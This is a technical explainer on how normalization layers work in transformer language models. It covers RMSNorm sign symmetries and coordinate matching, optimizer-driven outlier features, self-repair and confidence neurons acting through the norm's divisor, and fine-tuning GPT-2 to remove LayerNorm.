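Folding leaves the function unchanged, so we can't single out any axis of a pre-norm model's residual stream from the model's behaviour. An axis is special only because of how the designers parameterized the model and how training used those parameters. MLP neurons, by contrast, do define special axes, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately and they can't be rotated freely without changing the function. The numbering of the neurons is arbitrary, and in the gated MLPs of Llama and Qwen, so is each neuron's sign.

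Sweeney confirmed the algebra on seven models. Random changes of the permitted kind moved logits by at most about 0.0001, while independent sign flips in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, moved them by up to 105.8.

### Matching coordinates between two models

To find which coordinates of two models correspond, researchers usually run both models on the same text, correlate every coordinate of one with every coordinate of the other, and choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. Established methods of this kind search only over permutations, which suits LayerNorm. Under RMSNorm, a coordinate's true partner may have a correlation of -1 with it, in which case the method will not pair the two.

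Suppose three coordinates correspond in order, but the second and third have flipped signs. The correct pairing has correlations 1, -1 and -1, for a total of -1. If different coordinates are uncorrelated, swapping the last two partners gives 1, 0 and 0, for a total of 1, so matching by highest total correlation selects the wrong pairing. Sweeney proves that, for uncorrelated coordinates and at least two flipped signs, the share of correct matches approaches the share of unflipped coordinates as the amount of text grows, which is about half when signs are random.

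Maximizing the total absolute correlation fixes this, and the signs of the chosen pairs' correlations then give the signs of the permutation. In the example, the correct pairing now scores 3 and the wrong one 1. Sweeney applied a known signed permutation to three RMSNorm models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested both methods. Matching by raw correlation recovered 49.4 to 49.9% of the permutation, and absolute correlation recovered all of it.

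Sweeney then used known permutations to test transfers from a model to its relabelled copy. One test used a sentiment-classification adapter, which is a small set of trained weight changes. Another averaged the weights of two models and measured the merge barrier, which is the most that the loss along the path between them rises above a straight line joining the losses at the two ends.

| Test | No correction | Permutation only | Permutation and signs |
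|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter accuracy, Qwen2.5-1.5B (originally 0.945) | 0.622 | 0.523 | 0.944 |
| Adapter accuracy, TinyLlama (originally 0.950) | 0.770 | 0.795 | 0.950 |
| Merge barrier, Llama 2 7B | 6.14 | 7.69 | 0.00 |
| Merge barrier, TinyLlama | 6.36 | 6.47 | 0.00 |

Correcting the permutation but not the signs can be worse than correcting neither, because averaging a weight of 0.8 with its sign-flipped counterpart, -0.8, gives zero.

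Steering vectors, which researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour, follow the same rule. In TinyLlama, correctly transformed vectors for sentiment, sycophancy and refusal had the same effects as the originals to within 0.00003, but the transformation almost completely changed which ten coordinates were largest.

Sweeney proposes using this to audit papers that publish coordinate names. The auditor relabels the model's coordinates, confirms that its outputs are unchanged, repeats the analysis and maps the names back. For attributions based on gradient times activation in four language models, none of the top ten indices matched the originals before mapping, and all ten matched afterwards. The audit can expose mistakes in how a pipeline handles coordinates, but a meaningless list of coordinates would also pass.

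### Related and unrelated models

Because Sweeney scrambled the models on purpose, the tests in the table had to come out as they did if the code was correct. They show how much is lost by ignoring signs after a scramble, but not whether ordinary training scrambles coordinates.

Models descended from the same base mostly keep the same coordinate numbering. When Sweeney matched Qwen2.5-1.5B to its mathematics version, 96.2% of coordinates matched the coordinate with the same number. The figure was 100% for the base and instruction-tuned versions of three other models, and for TinyLlama and two continuations of its training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched its parent, the mathematics version, at 100%, the original Qwen2.5 base at 89.6%, and the previous generation, Qwen2-1.5B, at 0.2%.

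A coordinate can keep its index while what it represents changes. In the pair with 96.2% retention, the median correlation between matched coordinates was only 0.30. When Sweeney applied a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model to the mathematics model, it left 67% of the variance unexplained, compared with 33% for one trained from scratch on the mathematics model. Keeping the original numbering still worked better than fitting a new one, since a fitted permutation left 82% unexplained and a fitted signed permutation left 94%. None of the 29 sign flips fitted on one set of texts recurred on all three other sets.

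Matching can fail even when coordinates haven't moved. Sweeney gave copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B known relabellings of their coordinates, then fine-tuned each for 1,500 steps. Comparing the final models directly recovered 60.3% of the coordinates, and chaining matches between checkpoints two steps apart recovered 91.1%. The initial relabelling was still correct for every coordinate, so the errors came from the matching. For Llama 3.2 1B, chaining did slightly worse than direct comparison, at 66.9% against 70.3%. In the worst run, two bad matches corrupted everything after them.

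No complete coordinate numbering carried over between separately pretrained models. Sweeney fitted maps from Qwen2-1.5B to Qwen2.5-1.5B and tested them on new text. The best signed permutation had an $R^2$ of -0.72, which is worse than predicting each coordinate's average. A rotation reached 0.15 and an unrestricted linear map 0.47, so the models share some structure, but along different axes. About half the signs in a signed permutation fit are negative, but this isn't evidence of real sign flips, because Sweeney got the same proportion after shuffling the data so that no true correspondence remained.

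A few coordinates did correspond between the 0.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. Of 896 coordinates, 28 kept the same partner and relative sign on three kinds of text, and ten of these had the opposite sign to their partner. Sweeney pushed a coordinate in one model by eight standard deviations, pushed its partner in the other, and compared the changes in the logits. For the ten opposite-signed pairs, the changes correlated at 0.185 with the sign flipped and -0.010 without the flip, compared with 0.022 for random coordinates. The signs are therefore real for these ten pairs, but the correlation is weak, and all 28 pairs cover only 3% of the stream.

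Some evidence also suggests that signs matter in independently trained models. Sweeney trained two 10-million-parameter RMSNorm models from different seeds on the same data. Fitting a permutation cut the merge barrier from 1.68 to 0.66, and also allowing sign flips cut it to 0.42. This result comes from one pair of tiny models trained for 1,000 steps.

### Why training produces special coordinates

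Trained language models usually have a few residual coordinates with much larger values than the rest. This is puzzling given the symmetries, because a rotated model could spread those values over every coordinate and make the same predictions. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) provisionally attributed the large values to Adam, the standard optimizer for language models. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, they had confidently ruled out LayerNorm and rounding error as causes.

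Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam also divides each entry of the step by a running average of that entry's size, so its first step is about the same size in every coordinate. For a gradient of (4, 1), SGD moves along (4, 1) and Adam along (1, 1). In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (3.54, -2.12) and Adam's step is (1, -1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates. SGD's step is still along (4, 1) after rotating back. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* extends this to a whole training run, where rotating the parameters, training and undoing the rotation yields the same model with SGD but a different one with Adam. Permuting coordinates or flipping their signs makes no such difference with Adam, so it has the same symmetries as an RMSNorm with its gain in place.

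Adam's dependence on the axes affects how well it trains. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that randomly rotating all the parameters slowed GPT-2's training by 16%. Rotations computed from the gradients improved training, so the usual axes weren't the best ones.

*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested the connection to outliers by training 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models with different optimizers. They measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. It is about 3 for normally distributed values and grows as a few coordinates dominate. All the models below used a modified softmax that lets an attention head attend to nothing.

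| Optimizer | Norm | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | LayerNorm | 244.7 | 26.5 |
| Adam | RMSNorm, one gain per coordinate | 230.4 | 26.6 |
| Adam | RMSNorm, single gain | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | RMSNorm, single gain | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | RMSNorm, single gain | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | RMSNorm, single gain | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, single gain | 3.0 | 26.8 |
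| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one gain per coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | 188.4 | 26.6 |

Outliers persisted under Adam when all coordinates shared one gain, so separate gains aren't necessary for them. RMSProp, which also rescales each coordinate separately, produced them too, while SGD almost eliminated them. The SGD models trained for eight times as many steps, so their perplexities aren't comparable with the others. Kaul and colleagues propose an optimizer, OrthoAdam, that avoids the outliers by rotating the gradient with a fixed random matrix, taking an Adam step and rotating the step back. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, combining OrthoAdam with the modified softmax reduced kurtosis at positions after the first token from 352 to 3.0 without worsening perplexity.

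Kaul and colleagues call adaptive optimizers the primary cause, but the last two rows of the table complicate this claim. With separate gains for each coordinate, the outliers returned under OrthoAdam, and with RMSNorm they were worse than under Adam. They also returned, with a kurtosis of 323, when a single-gain model used the ordinary softmax. The symmetries suggest why gains matter, since a separate gain for each coordinate ties the model to its axes under any optimizer. The experiments therefore show that changing the optimizer can remove outliers in a model whose other parts have already changed, but not that it would do so in an ordinary Llama.

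He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, found a larger effect in a standard design. In a 125-million-parameter model with ordinary LayerNorm, replacing Adam with SOAP, which runs Adam in a rotated coordinate system learned from the gradients, reduced their version of kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1. This measure has a minimum of 1, so the numbers aren't comparable with those of Kaul and colleagues. Learned rotations may work better than fixed random ones, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

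He et al. also found outliers with every norm they tried, including one with no gain, which agrees with the Anthropic result. But removing the norms from the residual blocks, and adding QK-norm and smaller block outputs to keep training stable, almost eliminated the outliers. In 7-billion-parameter models trained with Adam, average kurtosis exceeded 600 with pre-norm and stayed below 10 without it, at a similar loss. They conclude that extreme outliers come from an interaction between pre-norm layers and optimizers that treat each coordinate separately.

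He and colleagues base their explanation on an identity. For activations of fixed overall size, the summed squared similarity between token vectors equals a multiple of kurtosis plus the summed squared similarity between different coordinates. If the token vectors become more alike, at least one of kurtosis and the similarity between coordinates must therefore increase, but the identity doesn't determine which. He and colleagues say that their argument is not fully rigorous. In a pre-norm model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer whose kurtosis passed 1,000 also had the most similar token vectors, with an average similarity above 0.8.

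More recent work has mostly built on this account. *S2D (2026)* attributes the extreme sizes to the optimizer, relying on earlier experiments for that causal claim, and holds that the main directions in the weights carry meaning. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI (2026)*, the developers of GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 used a different optimizer, Muon, for pretraining. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam (2026)* describes Muon as using the structure of the whole gradient matrix, whereas Adam divides entry by entry. If the accumulated gradient is $U\Sigma V^\top$, Muon's step is proportional to $UV^\top$, so rotating the stream rotates the step. Muon therefore removes one reason for special coordinates, but it applies only to the hidden weight matrices, so gains and embeddings can still favour particular axes. Findings about outliers in Adam-trained models need to be checked again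 in models trained with Muon.

### The all-ones direction

An RMSNorm model could store information along the all-ones direction, which LayerNorm discards. To see whether models do, Gupta and colleagues measured the angle between that direction and the residual stream. It averaged 90.01 degrees in Llama 3 8B, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and 89.47 degrees in Llama 2 7B, although RMSNorm doesn't force the two to be perpendicular. Four of the five LayerNorm models also averaged between 88.7 and 89.9 degrees before normalization. The fifth, GPT-2 XL, averaged 101.5 degrees, so subtracting the mean removes about 4% of a typical vector's squared length.

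Gupta and colleagues conclude that subtracting the mean is redundant, though they acknowledge that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. In 4,096 dimensions, the angle between two random directions typically differs from 90 degrees by about 0.9 degrees. The sign symmetry makes the Llama result even less surprising. Flipping the signs of half the coordinates throughout an RMSNorm model turns the all-ones direction into a mixture of ones and minus ones without changing any output. The all-ones direction is one of $2^{d}$ equivalent sign patterns, and neither RMSNorm nor Adam treats it differently from the others. The small spread in Llama 3 could come from similarity between different tokens' vectors rather than from training pushing them away from the all-ones direction.

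For most trained models, mean subtraction has little to remove, so LayerNorm and RMSNorm do nearly the same thing to a typical vector. This doesn't show that they lead to the same mechanisms, because the mean component can be small and still matter if later weights amplify it, and Gupta and colleagues measured only its size. A more direct test would be to subtract the mean throughout Llama 3 and see how much its predictions change.

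## What normalization does inside trained models

Folding and centring can remove a normalization layer's gain, bias and mean subtraction, but not its division by the vector's size. This division complicates attribution. Some neurons in trained models change a prediction's confidence mainly by changing the divisor.

### Why the division cannot be folded away

Folding combines matrices, so it can absorb only linear operations. Rescaling a vector to length 1 is not linear, because rescaling two vectors and then adding them can give a different result from adding them first. For example, (3, 0) and (0, 4) rescale to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which add up to (1, 1), but the original vectors add up to (3, 4), which rescales to (0.6, 0.8).

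The division also constrains a model's outputs. RMSNorm gives all vectors the same length before applying the gain, so they lie on a sphere. The gain and the unembedding stretch this sphere into an ellipse, and *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) points out that the model's outputs all lie on it. Without the division, the logits would grow in proportion to the stream vector's length, so they could lie at any distance from the centre.

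Direct logit attribution freezes the final norm's divisor so that, for a given input, the norm and the unembedding form a single linear map. Each logit is then exactly the sum of the components' contributions, plus any bias. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) still uses this method, holding the scale fixed "to first order".

Freezing the normalization divisor works well for small changes at right angles to the residual stream vector, because they hardly affect its length. It fails for changes along the vector, however small. For example, stretching (3, 4) by 1% leaves the normalized vector at (0.6, 0.8), but with the divisor frozen, every logit would grow by 1%.

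### The error from a frozen scale

Let $r$ be the final stream vector after centring, $c$ one component's centred output, and $s$ the scale. With the component present, the normalized vector is $r/s(r)$. Without it, and with all other components unchanged, the vector is $(r-c)/s(r-c)$. The difference is the component's true direct effect, and writing $r$ as $c+(r-c)$ splits it in two:

$$\frac{r}{s(r)}-\frac{r-c}{s(r-c)}=\frac{c}{s(r)}+(r-c)\left(\frac{1}{s(r)}-\frac{1}{s(r-c)}\right)$$

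The first term on the right is the frozen-scale estimate, so the second is what the estimate leaves out. Multiplying both by the folded unembedding gives the effects on the logits. The same formula holds for RMSNorm with the centring removed.

A norm that rescales vectors to length 1 turns the stream $r=(3,4)$ into (0.6, 0.8). The frozen estimate of the effect of the component $c=(3,0)$ divides it by the stream's length, 5, which gives (0.6, 0). Removing the component leaves (0, 4), which the norm rescales to (0, 1), so the true effect is (0.6, 0.8) minus (0, 1), or (0.6, -0.2). The component's second coordinate is 0, but its presence lowers the second coordinate of the norm's output from 1 to 0.8.

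The error always points along $r-c$, the sum of everything else in the stream, so it scales the other components' contributions to all logits by the same factor. This makes the model more or less confident without changing how those components rank the tokens. The error is largest, relative to the component's own contribution, when the component adds little to a prediction that the rest of the model strongly supports.

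Removing a component usually reduces the norm of the residual stream. The norm always falls if the component's output is orthogonal to the rest of the stream or points in roughly the same direction, and unrelated vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal. The norm rises only if the component was cancelling enough of what the other components wrote.

### Self-repair through the final norm

Ablating an attention head often reduces the correct token's logit by less than the head's direct contribution. Researchers call this self-repair and had attributed it to later heads and MLPs changing their outputs in response. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that the final norm accounts for some of it.

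They first computed the head's direct effect on the correct token's logit with a frozen scale. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, ran the rest of the model and measured how much the logit changed. Self-repair is the gap between this change and the change in the head's direct effect. If removing a head's contribution of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

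In Pythia-160M, attention and MLP blocks run in parallel, so the output of a head in the last layer passes only through the final LayerNorm and the unembedding. Any self-repair after such a head is ablated must therefore come from the LayerNorm. Rushing and Nanda ablated one of these heads, L11H2, over a million tokens and examined the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. They counted how often the ablation reduced LayerNorm's divisor and so amplified everything left in the residual stream.

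| Replacement for the head's output | Tokens with a smaller divisor |
|---|---|
| its output on unrelated text | 90.66% |
| its average output | 98.75% |
| zeros | 100% |

The result for zeros mostly reflects geometry, since removing a vector from a sum usually shortens the sum. Substituting an output from unrelated text adds back some length, so the 90.66% figure is more informative. It suggests that on these tokens the head's output was unusually large or pointed in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda favour the second explanation because when this head strongly supports the correct token, other components probably do too. The percentages therefore describe the head where it is most active and may be lower on ordinary tokens.

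Even a small change in the divisor can hide much of a head's contribution. Suppose the correct token leads a rival by 10 logits, and one head directly provides 0.5 of that lead. If removing the head shrinks the divisor by a factor of 1.02, the other 9.5 logits grow to 9.69. The lead falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so the ablation hides almost 40% of the head's contribution. If the head had provided only 0.15, the lead would rise to about 10.05, and the head would look harmful although it was helping. Rushing and Nanda observed this reversal in another last-layer head of Pythia-160M, where replacing the head's output with zeros sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head's direct effect was positive.

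In many layers across several models, LayerNorm repaired an average of about 30% of a head's direct effect. This figure is only a rough guide, because the raw ratios were too extreme to average and Rushing and Nanda had to clip each token's value to between 0 and 100%. They point out that the same average could arise if the repair exceeded the direct effect on about 30% of tokens. In places they also describe the 30% as a share of all self-repair, although they measured it as a share of direct effect.

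Later components do the rest of the repair. For example, some MLP neurons normally cancel part of a head's output, and cancel less when the head is removed. These neurons respond to the content of that output, while the divisor responds only to the norm of the residual stream. The divisor's share of self-repair is therefore a by-product of normalization, and explaining it requires no backup mechanism.

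Rushing and Nanda suggest that researchers either avoid zero ablation or freeze the norm during ablations. Freezing the norm measures what a head writes, while recomputing it measures how the prediction changes without the head. Reporting both would show how much of the head's contribution the norm hides. Researchers who only want to know which heads belong to a mechanism can often ignore the difference, because a few heads usually matter far more than the others, though heads near the cut-off are more likely to be misclassified.

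### Neurons that act through the divisor

GPT-2's last MLP contains a few neurons with large output weights that barely affect the logits directly. Because weight decay penalizes large weights, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, suspected that these neurons influence the output in some other way. They found that the neurons write into directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero, and affect the output by changing the final LayerNorm's divisor. They call these neurons entropy neurons (also known as confidence neurons), after entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is.

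For example, suppose the stream is (3, 4, 0) and the unembedding gives the third coordinate zero weight. Rescaling the stream to length 1 turns the first two coordinates into 0.6 and 0.8. If two tokens' logits are five times these numbers, the logits are 3 and 4, and softmax gives the second token a probability of 73%. Now a neuron adds (0, 0, 5). The stream's length rises from 5 to 7.07, the logits shrink to 2.12 and 2.83, and the second token's probability drops to 67%. The order of the tokens is the same, but the model is less confident. Direct logit attribution with a frozen scale misses this effect because it gives the neuron a contribution of zero.

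Stolfo and colleagues used a singular value decomposition to find the ignored directions. It sorts perpendicular directions of the residual stream by how strongly the unembedding amplifies them. GPT-2 small has 768 such directions, and amplification drops almost to zero around the 755th. The six confidence neurons they selected write almost only to the few directions after the drop.

They then separated the two routes by which a neuron can affect the output. They set each neuron's activation to its average and measured the absolute change in loss, once with the divisor recomputed (the total effect) and once with it frozen (the direct effect). For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two effects were about the same. For the confidence neurons, the direct effect was much smaller, in some cases a small fraction of the total. In versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm, ablating confidence neurons has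 almost no effect, according to *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*.

One GPT-2 neuron, 11.2378, lowers the model's confidence through this mechanism, which slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong. The neuron is especially active on repeated text, where induction heads (heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next) make the model very confident. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 100-token passages twice in a row and kept the neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average during the second copy. Entropy fell by up to 70%, compared with up to 20% for short repetitions in ordinary web text.

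### What the choice of norm changes

Llama 2 7B has the same kind of neurons, although it uses RMSNorm. A distinct group in its last layer writes mainly into the 40 directions that the unembedding amplifies least, and affects the loss largely through RMSNorm's divisor. The mechanism therefore requires only a divisor that depends on directions the unembedding barely amplifies, which both LayerNorm and RMSNorm have. It doesn't require mean subtraction or a bias.

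Nor does the norm type predict how much of the neurons' effect passes through the divisor:

| Model | Norm type | Share of effect through the divisor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | LayerNorm | about 80% |
| Llama 2 7B | RMSNorm | about 80% |
| Pythia 410M and 1B | LayerNorm | 30–40% |
| Gemma 2B | RMSNorm | 30–40% |

The share is one minus the ratio of direct to total effect, so 80% means that freezing the divisor removes four fifths of the change in loss. These models differ in training data, size and much else, so we can't rule out from the table that norm type affects the share. Stolfo and colleagues suggest dropout, which randomly zeroes activations during training, as one possible cause of the variation. They compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in dropout. The version trained with dropout had lower singular values in its unembedding, especially among the ten or so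 smallest. The comparison covers only one pair of models and doesn't include the neurons themselves.

Where the norms sit could matter more than their type. OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 normalize each block's output, so a neuron with a very large output shrinks the contributions of the other neurons in its block instead of just making the residual stream longer. The neuron can still turn more of the block's output towards directions the unembedding ignores, but it has less control over the final norm's divisor. Stolfo and colleagues didn't test this because none of their models has an output norm.

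### Confidence neurons in newer models

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, found neurons of this type in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-1.5 and Pythia-1.4B. They gave the models a false statement followed by its opening words, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", to see whether the models would copy the false answer. Setting the neurons to their average activations changed the source of the answer (the prompt, the model's own knowledge or neither) in only 0.1 to 1.0% of cases, though this was more than for 91 to 99% of random neuron sets of the same size. Because the researchers didn't freeze the divisor, their experiment doesn't show which route the effect takes.

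They also found that the selected neurons in Llama 3 8B have smaller output weights than other neurons, the opposite of GPT-2. Part of the reason may be that the size of a neuron's output weights means less in Llama 3. Its MLP multiplies two projections of the input, so the model's predictions stay the same if a neuron's weights in the projection without an activation function are tripled and its output weights are divided by three. GPT-2 has no equivalent rescaling.

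This affects a finding about post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that base models and their post-trained versions have largely the same confidence neurons, and concludes that these neurons can't explain why the two differ in confidence. But the search considered only the quarter of neurons with the largest output weights, which may have excluded the relevant neurons in Llama models. It also compared only weights, which wouldn't show whether the same neurons were more or less active after post-training, as they could be.

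Two other studies support parts of the original account. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studied sparse autoencoder features instead of single neurons. Some features in the directions that the unembedding nearly ignores changed the output's entropy far more than random features did, and a further intervention on one of them suggested that it acts through RMSNorm. Other features in the same directions had almost no effect. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, studied models answering questions about a supplied text. Setting 30 suspected confidence neurons to their average values lowered entropy in all three models tested, but doing the same to random neurons changed almost nothing. They argue that induction heads activate these neurons even when the copied answer is correct, so entropy can make a well-supported answer look doubtful. They assume that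 the neurons act through the divisor but didn't test this separately.

Directions that the unembedding nearly ignores can still affect which token the model ranks as most probable. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, examined the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least in ten Pythia, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models. Xu replaced the stream's component in these directions with its average while holding the divisor fixed. This moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but it changed the most probable token in 25 to 48% of documents, compared with 10 to 29% for the random changes.

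This is because the size of a logit change weights every token in the vocabulary equally, while a prediction depends mostly on a few plausible ones. If "cup" and "glass" are the two likely continuations, a small change in the difference between their logits can reverse the prediction even if the other logits hardly move. Xu found that the leading candidates differ unusually strongly along the least amplified directions.

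Xu's result is compatible with the evidence from GPT-2, where Stolfo and colleagues measured the neurons' direct effects and found them small. Xu also changed everything the stream held in a wider band of directions, not just the output of a few neurons. But Xu's result means that a neuron writing into weakly amplified directions may still affect the prediction directly, which could be why so much of the effect in Pythia bypasses the divisor. Researchers therefore need to measure both the direct effect and the effect through the divisor, because they can't infer the route from the direction alone.

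Qwen3 has a few directions that come much closer to having no effect on the logits. Xu found two in the 8-billion-parameter model and three in the 1.7-billion one, and traced them to coordinates where the final norm's gain is close to zero. RMSNorm computes its divisor before applying the gain, so these coordinates count fully towards the stream's length but contribute almost nothing to the logits. They made up 43% of the squared length of Xu's changes in the larger model and 38% in the smaller one. A researcher who inspects the raw unembedding could miss them, because the near-zero gain is stored in the norm until someone folds it into the unembedding.

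## Taking LayerNorm out of a trained model

Direct logit attribution treats the final norm's divisor as a constant. Researchers can make it actually constant by replacing each LayerNorm's standard deviation with a fixed number, then fine-tuning the model (training it a little further) until it works again. The resulting language model has no normalization, which makes it easier to analyse. Comparing it with the original shows which behaviours depended on the division.

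### The procedure

The replacement layer, called FakeLN, keeps LayerNorm's mean subtraction, gain and bias and changes only the divisor:

$$\text{FakeLN}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}+\beta$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation averaged over many tokens. Because $\bar\sigma$ is fixed, the whole layer can be folded into the weights that follow it.

The earlier example vector, (1, 2, 3, 6), has a standard deviation of 1.87, and (2, 4, 6, 12) has one of 3.74. LayerNorm turns both into (-1.07, -0.53, 0, 1.60). If we still subtract each vector's mean but divide both by the average of the two standard deviations, 2.81, the first becomes (-0.71, -0.36, 0, 1.07) and the second (-1.43, -0.71, 0, 2.14). The next block now receives vectors that differ in size, a difference LayerNorm used to remove, so its weights have to adapt.

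Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, developed the method on GPT-2 Small. The standard deviation varies little between tokens, except that it is much larger at the first position and at end-of-text tokens. Freezing every norm at once still broke the model beyond repair. The loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct next token) became undefined or stayed far above 20, whereas guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives 10.8. The loss recovered each time when the norms were frozen one after another, with some fine-tuning in between.

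Baroni, Khara and colleagues, in *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to the 1.5 billion parameters of GPT-2 XL. Their 2025 preprint, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, gives this schedule for GPT-2 Small, with about half a million tokens per step:

1. Fine-tune the unmodified model for 20 steps.
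2. Freeze the norm before the first layer's MLP, then the same norm in the next layer every two steps.
3. From step 44, freeze the norm before attention in the same way, but only where it feeds the queries and keys.
4. From step 68, freeze it where it feeds the values, one layer every three steps.
5. Freeze the final norm at step 104 and continue fine-tuning until step 300.

Heimersheim found this order by trial and error. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, freezing the final norm last raised the loss only slightly, but freezing it first raised the loss much more. One run that began with the final norm still had a loss of 3.138 after 400 further iterations, though it had also skipped the initial fine-tuning. The values were the most sensitive part of attention, which is why they have a separate stage. Baroni's team also saw gradients explode most often at that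 stage. In some runs, they could freeze the MLP norms or the query-key norms in all layers at once, but the value norms always needed gaps between layers.

The first token and end-of-text tokens required extra care because their standard deviations are so large. Heimersheim gave them a separate constant and withdrew this exception near the end of fine-tuning. For all four model sizes, the 2025 team instead relied on an auxiliary loss, which they add to the ordinary prediction loss:

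$$\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}=\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[(\sigma-\hat\sigma)^2\big]$$

The penalty applies to every token whose standard deviation $\sigma$ at the final norm differs from $\hat\sigma$, the batch average over all tokens except the first token and end-of-text tokens. Because these excluded tokens are still penalized, training pulls their standard deviations towards those of the rest. The team also recomputed each $\bar\sigma$ during fine-tuning, because the standard deviations drift as the weights change, and fixed it only when they froze that norm.

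Heimersheim could not fold the final LayerNorm's gain and bias into the released model, because GPT-2 has tied embeddings and no output bias, so he left them as a separate linear layer. To stop standard GPT-2 code from dividing by the standard deviation, he set the normally tiny constant under the square root to $10^{12}$, which fixes the divisor at about a million, and multiplied the gain by a million to compensate. According to a comment under the post, TransformerLens overwrites this constant when it loads the model. Unless the user restores it, the model will normalize again, with gains a million times too large.

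### What it costs

Heimersheim's best model took 1,200 steps of fine-tuning, or roughly 600 million tokens. Its loss on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, was 3.000, compared with 3.095 for the original model and 2.966 for a control fine-tuned equally long with LayerNorm in place. On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, the losses were 2.900, 2.856 and 2.850, in the same order. Heimersheim estimated that a loss increase of 0.05 is equivalent to cutting the model's parameters by about a fifth, from 117 million to 93 million.

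The later version needed only 300 steps for GPT-2 Small and 800 for GPT-2 XL. The team again compared each model with the original and with a control given ordinary fine-tuning. They tested on OpenWebText and on a version of The Pile without any sequences containing a token that never occurs in OpenWebText.

| Model | OpenWebText: original | fine-tuned | LayerNorm-free | Filtered Pile: original | fine-tuned | LayerNorm-free |
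|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

On OpenWebText, all four LayerNorm-free models have a lower loss than the original, but only because they had just been trained on that dataset. On the filtered Pile, the original has the lowest loss, partly because fine-tuning itself raises the loss there. GPT-2 Large's loss rises by 0.081 in total, and ordinary fine-tuning alone accounts for 0.073 of that. The fine-tuned control is therefore a better baseline than the original. Relative to that control, removing LayerNorm raises the loss by 0.064 in GPT-2 Small, which means that the model gives the correct token about 6% less probability on (geometric) average. In GPT-2 Large, the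 loss rises by 0.009, or about 1% less probability.

Fine-tuning for longer did not close the gap. The team take this as a sign that LayerNorm makes a small but lasting contribution.

The preprint's abstract concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The abstract of the published paper, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, states only that LayerNorm is not essential at inference for comparable performance "in these models". The narrower claim fits the evidence better, because a model that learns to work without LayerNorm in a few hundred steps may still have been using it before those steps.

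Both abstracts also report that the fine-tuning data needed grows more slowly than the model. From Small to XL, parameters increase twelvefold, while tokens increase from about 157 million to 413 million. But this trend is based on four models with hand-tuned schedules, and the team acknowledges in its online post, also titled *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, that it lacks the data for a confident scaling law.

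### The failure of GPT-2 XL on three texts

On the unfiltered Pile, the LayerNorm-free GPT-2 XL has an average loss of 130.2, compared with 2.44 for the original. Its median loss is close to the original's, at 1.09 against 1.01. Three of the 10,000 test sequences cause the high average. According to *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, all three contain tokens or token combinations that are absent from the fine-tuning data, such as a tab or a form feed directly after a line break.

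One of the three is source code. The loss first exceeds 50 at a tab near the beginning, then returns to normal for most of the next hundred or so tokens. It jumps to about 600,000 at the brackets in `func init()` and stays in the thousands or higher for every later token listed.

A final LayerNorm would prevent losses this large because it limits how far apart the logits can be. Removing the norms inside the blocks probably increases the losses further, since a block that receives an unusually long vector can then pass an even longer one to the next block.

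The filtered Pile excludes such sequences, so the losses in the table don't reflect this weakness. Three sequences in 10,000 hardly affect research on ordinary text, but it is worth checking for them when running the model on code or unusually formatted text.

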